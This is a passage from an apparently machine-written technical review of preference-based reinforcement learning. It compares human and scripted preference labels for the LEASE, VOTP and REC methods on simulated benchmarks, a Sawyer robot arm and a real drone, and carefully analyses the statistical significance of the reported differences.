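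Liu and colleagues used scripted labels for their six Adroit datasets, where LEASE raised the average from 59.4 to 61.5 with CQL and from 67.1 to 71.3 with IQL. Compared with these gains, the gains with people's answers were larger with one algorithm and smaller with the other. Because the tasks also differ, this comparison can't isolate the effect of replacing scripted labels with people's answers.

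The results at least give no sign that pseudo-labels built on crowd workers' answers did serious harm. The largest drop on any of the six locomotion datasets was 0.7 points. A more direct test would check how often the reward model, trained with and without pseudo-labels, predicts people's choices in the 1,900 remaining answers for each dataset.

### Ten human answers instead of ten scripted ones

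Luu and colleagues directly compared people's answers with a script's in tests of VOTP, a method that infers extra labels by matching video clips. For the hopper and walker, they used human labels that Kim and colleagues had collected. For the Meta-World tasks, four people without a robotics background gave the answers.

| Dataset | Scripted teacher | Human teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 105.7 | 109.3 |
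| Walker2D, medium-replay | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Walker2D, medium-expert | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Door Open | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Drawer Open | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Plate Slide | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| Sweep Into | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 |

Most of the drop in the average comes from walker2d-medium-expert, where the score fell by 17.3 points. Without that dataset, the averages are 73.7 and 72.9. The 17.3-point drop is too large to come from variation between the five runs, whose standard deviations were 2.2 and 7.0, but the other six differences could all be due to chance.

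On walker2d-medium-expert, the policy trained with human answers also scored below the zero-reward control, which reached 100.7. Having only ten answers, or spreading them to thousands of other pairs, seems a likelier cause than human judgement alone. Kim and colleagues' ordinary reward model scored 108.3 on the same dataset without pseudo-labels, using human labels from the collection that Luu and colleagues also drew on.

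VOTP's lower threshold on the walker may have made it more vulnerable to unusual answers than the robot arm. With ten labelled pairs and an exact transport plan, reversing one answer can move an unlabelled pair's score by 0.2. On the hopper and walker datasets, where the threshold was 0.15 or 0.2, that is enough to give an evenly split pair a label. One unusual answer has less influence on Meta-World, where the threshold was at least 0.35. But performance on the hopper didn't fall, so a low threshold can't be the whole explanation.

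With human answers, VOTP beat the zero-reward control on six of the seven datasets. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary reward model trained on the same ten answers, so we can't tell how much the inferred labels added. Luu and colleagues' main experiments did include one for the hopper's medium-replay data, which also had human answers. The ordinary model scored 36.5, compared with 91.1 for VOTP and 9.3 for SURF. So with human answers, how a method infers labels can matter more than whether it infers them.

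### Five and ten answers on a robot arm

Luu and colleagues also tested VOTP on a real Sawyer arm with seven joints, using two tasks, lifting a banana from a plate and pulling open a drawer. An operator recorded 40 to 50 attempts at each task by steering the arm from a keyboard, and about half of them succeeded. The policy's inputs were camera images, the gripper's position, speed and rotation, and whether the gripper was open.

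A person then compared 5 pairs of clips for the banana and 10 for the drawer. Each clip was 16 steps long, or 1.6 seconds at the arm's ten steps per second, so the banana labels cover 16 seconds of footage. Another 2,000 pairs for the banana and 3,000 for the drawer were candidates for VOTP's pseudo-labels. Its threshold of 0.6 requires a margin of about three of the five labelled pairs for the banana, or six of the ten for the drawer.

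| Method | Lift banana | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying all the recordings | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Reward from human labels only | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Reward from human labels and VOTP | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of the pseudo-labels, since both policies had the same human answers and only one had pseudo-labels. But ten episodes per task are too few to establish much. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 44% to 97% for 8 successes in 10, and 19% to 81% for 5 in 10.

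If both policies really lifted the banana 65% of the time, one would still succeed at least three more times than the other in about a quarter of repeats of the experiment. Fisher's exact test, which measures how surprising a difference would be if the two methods were equally good, gives a p-value of 0.35 for the banana and 0.65 for the drawer. Combining the tasks gives 15 successes in 20 against 10 in 20, with a p-value of 0.19, still well above the usual limit of 0.05.

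An experiment would need about 40 episodes per policy to detect a true difference between 80% and 50% four times out of five, and more than 90 to detect one between 70% and 50% as reliably. Researchers would also have to repeat the labelling and training, not just run more episodes, to see how much the result depends on the training run or on which five pairs the person judged.

The advantage over copying the recordings is better supported, with 15 successes in 20 trials against 6 in 20 (p ≈ 0.01). But copying every recording is a weak baseline, because half of the recorded attempts failed. The operator could have marked each attempt as a success or failure in a few minutes. Testing against a policy that copies only the successes would show whether comparisons and pseudo-labels are worth the effort when someone already knows which recordings are good.

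The learned rewards may explain why the two reward-based policies performed differently. In one failed attempt at the banana task, the reward model trained on five labels gave high rewards during steps 11 to 20. VOTP's model gave clearly lower rewards to the failure than to a successful attempt. In the trials that Luu and colleagues illustrate, the policy without pseudo-labels grasped the banana and then released it without lifting it. These examples fit the success rates, but they are selected cases.

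### Acrobatics on a real drone

Merk and colleagues needed far more human effort for their drone. Collecting 1,000 answers took 4 hours and 43 minutes, including the policy's training time in the simulator. Their method, REC, changes how the reward model handles its uncertainty and uses no pseudo-labels.

REC trains five reward networks and treats each step's reward as a normal distribution, with the networks' average as its mean and their disagreement as its standard deviation. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean totals of two clips, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of those totals, the preference predictor becomes

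$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take two clips of 62 steps whose mean totals differ by 1. If the networks' scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 at each step, the predicted probability is 0.96. At 0.2 per step, it falls to 0.67. The Bradley-Terry formula would give 0.73 in both cases, because it ignores disagreement. LEASE uses the same kind of disagreement to reject pseudo-labels, while REC uses it to make predictions from the human labels less certain. REC also gives the policy a bonus for visiting states on which the networks disagree.

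In the simulator, with 1,000 scripted labels, REC reached 88.4% of the score of a policy trained on the hand-written reward, while an older preference method reached 55.2%. Their average scores over three runs were 382 and 239, with standard deviations of 81 and 158, so the difference could be due to chance.

Merk and colleagues then flew four policies on a real 220-gram drone without further training. One had learned from the hand-written reward, two from scripted labels and one from the human answers. All four flew continuous loops, even though the human labels contradicted the hand-written reward on 39% of pairs. The older preference method also succeeded, so the flights don't show that REC is needed. The trial also provides no success rate over repeated attempts.

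The drone also learned a vertical figure-eight from the annotator's answers. Preference learning is meant for tasks like this one, where nobody has written a reward and there is no simulator score to maximise or to check the result against. Merk and colleagues had already done without that score when they trained the loop from human answers, and the annotator chose which version of the policy to fly.
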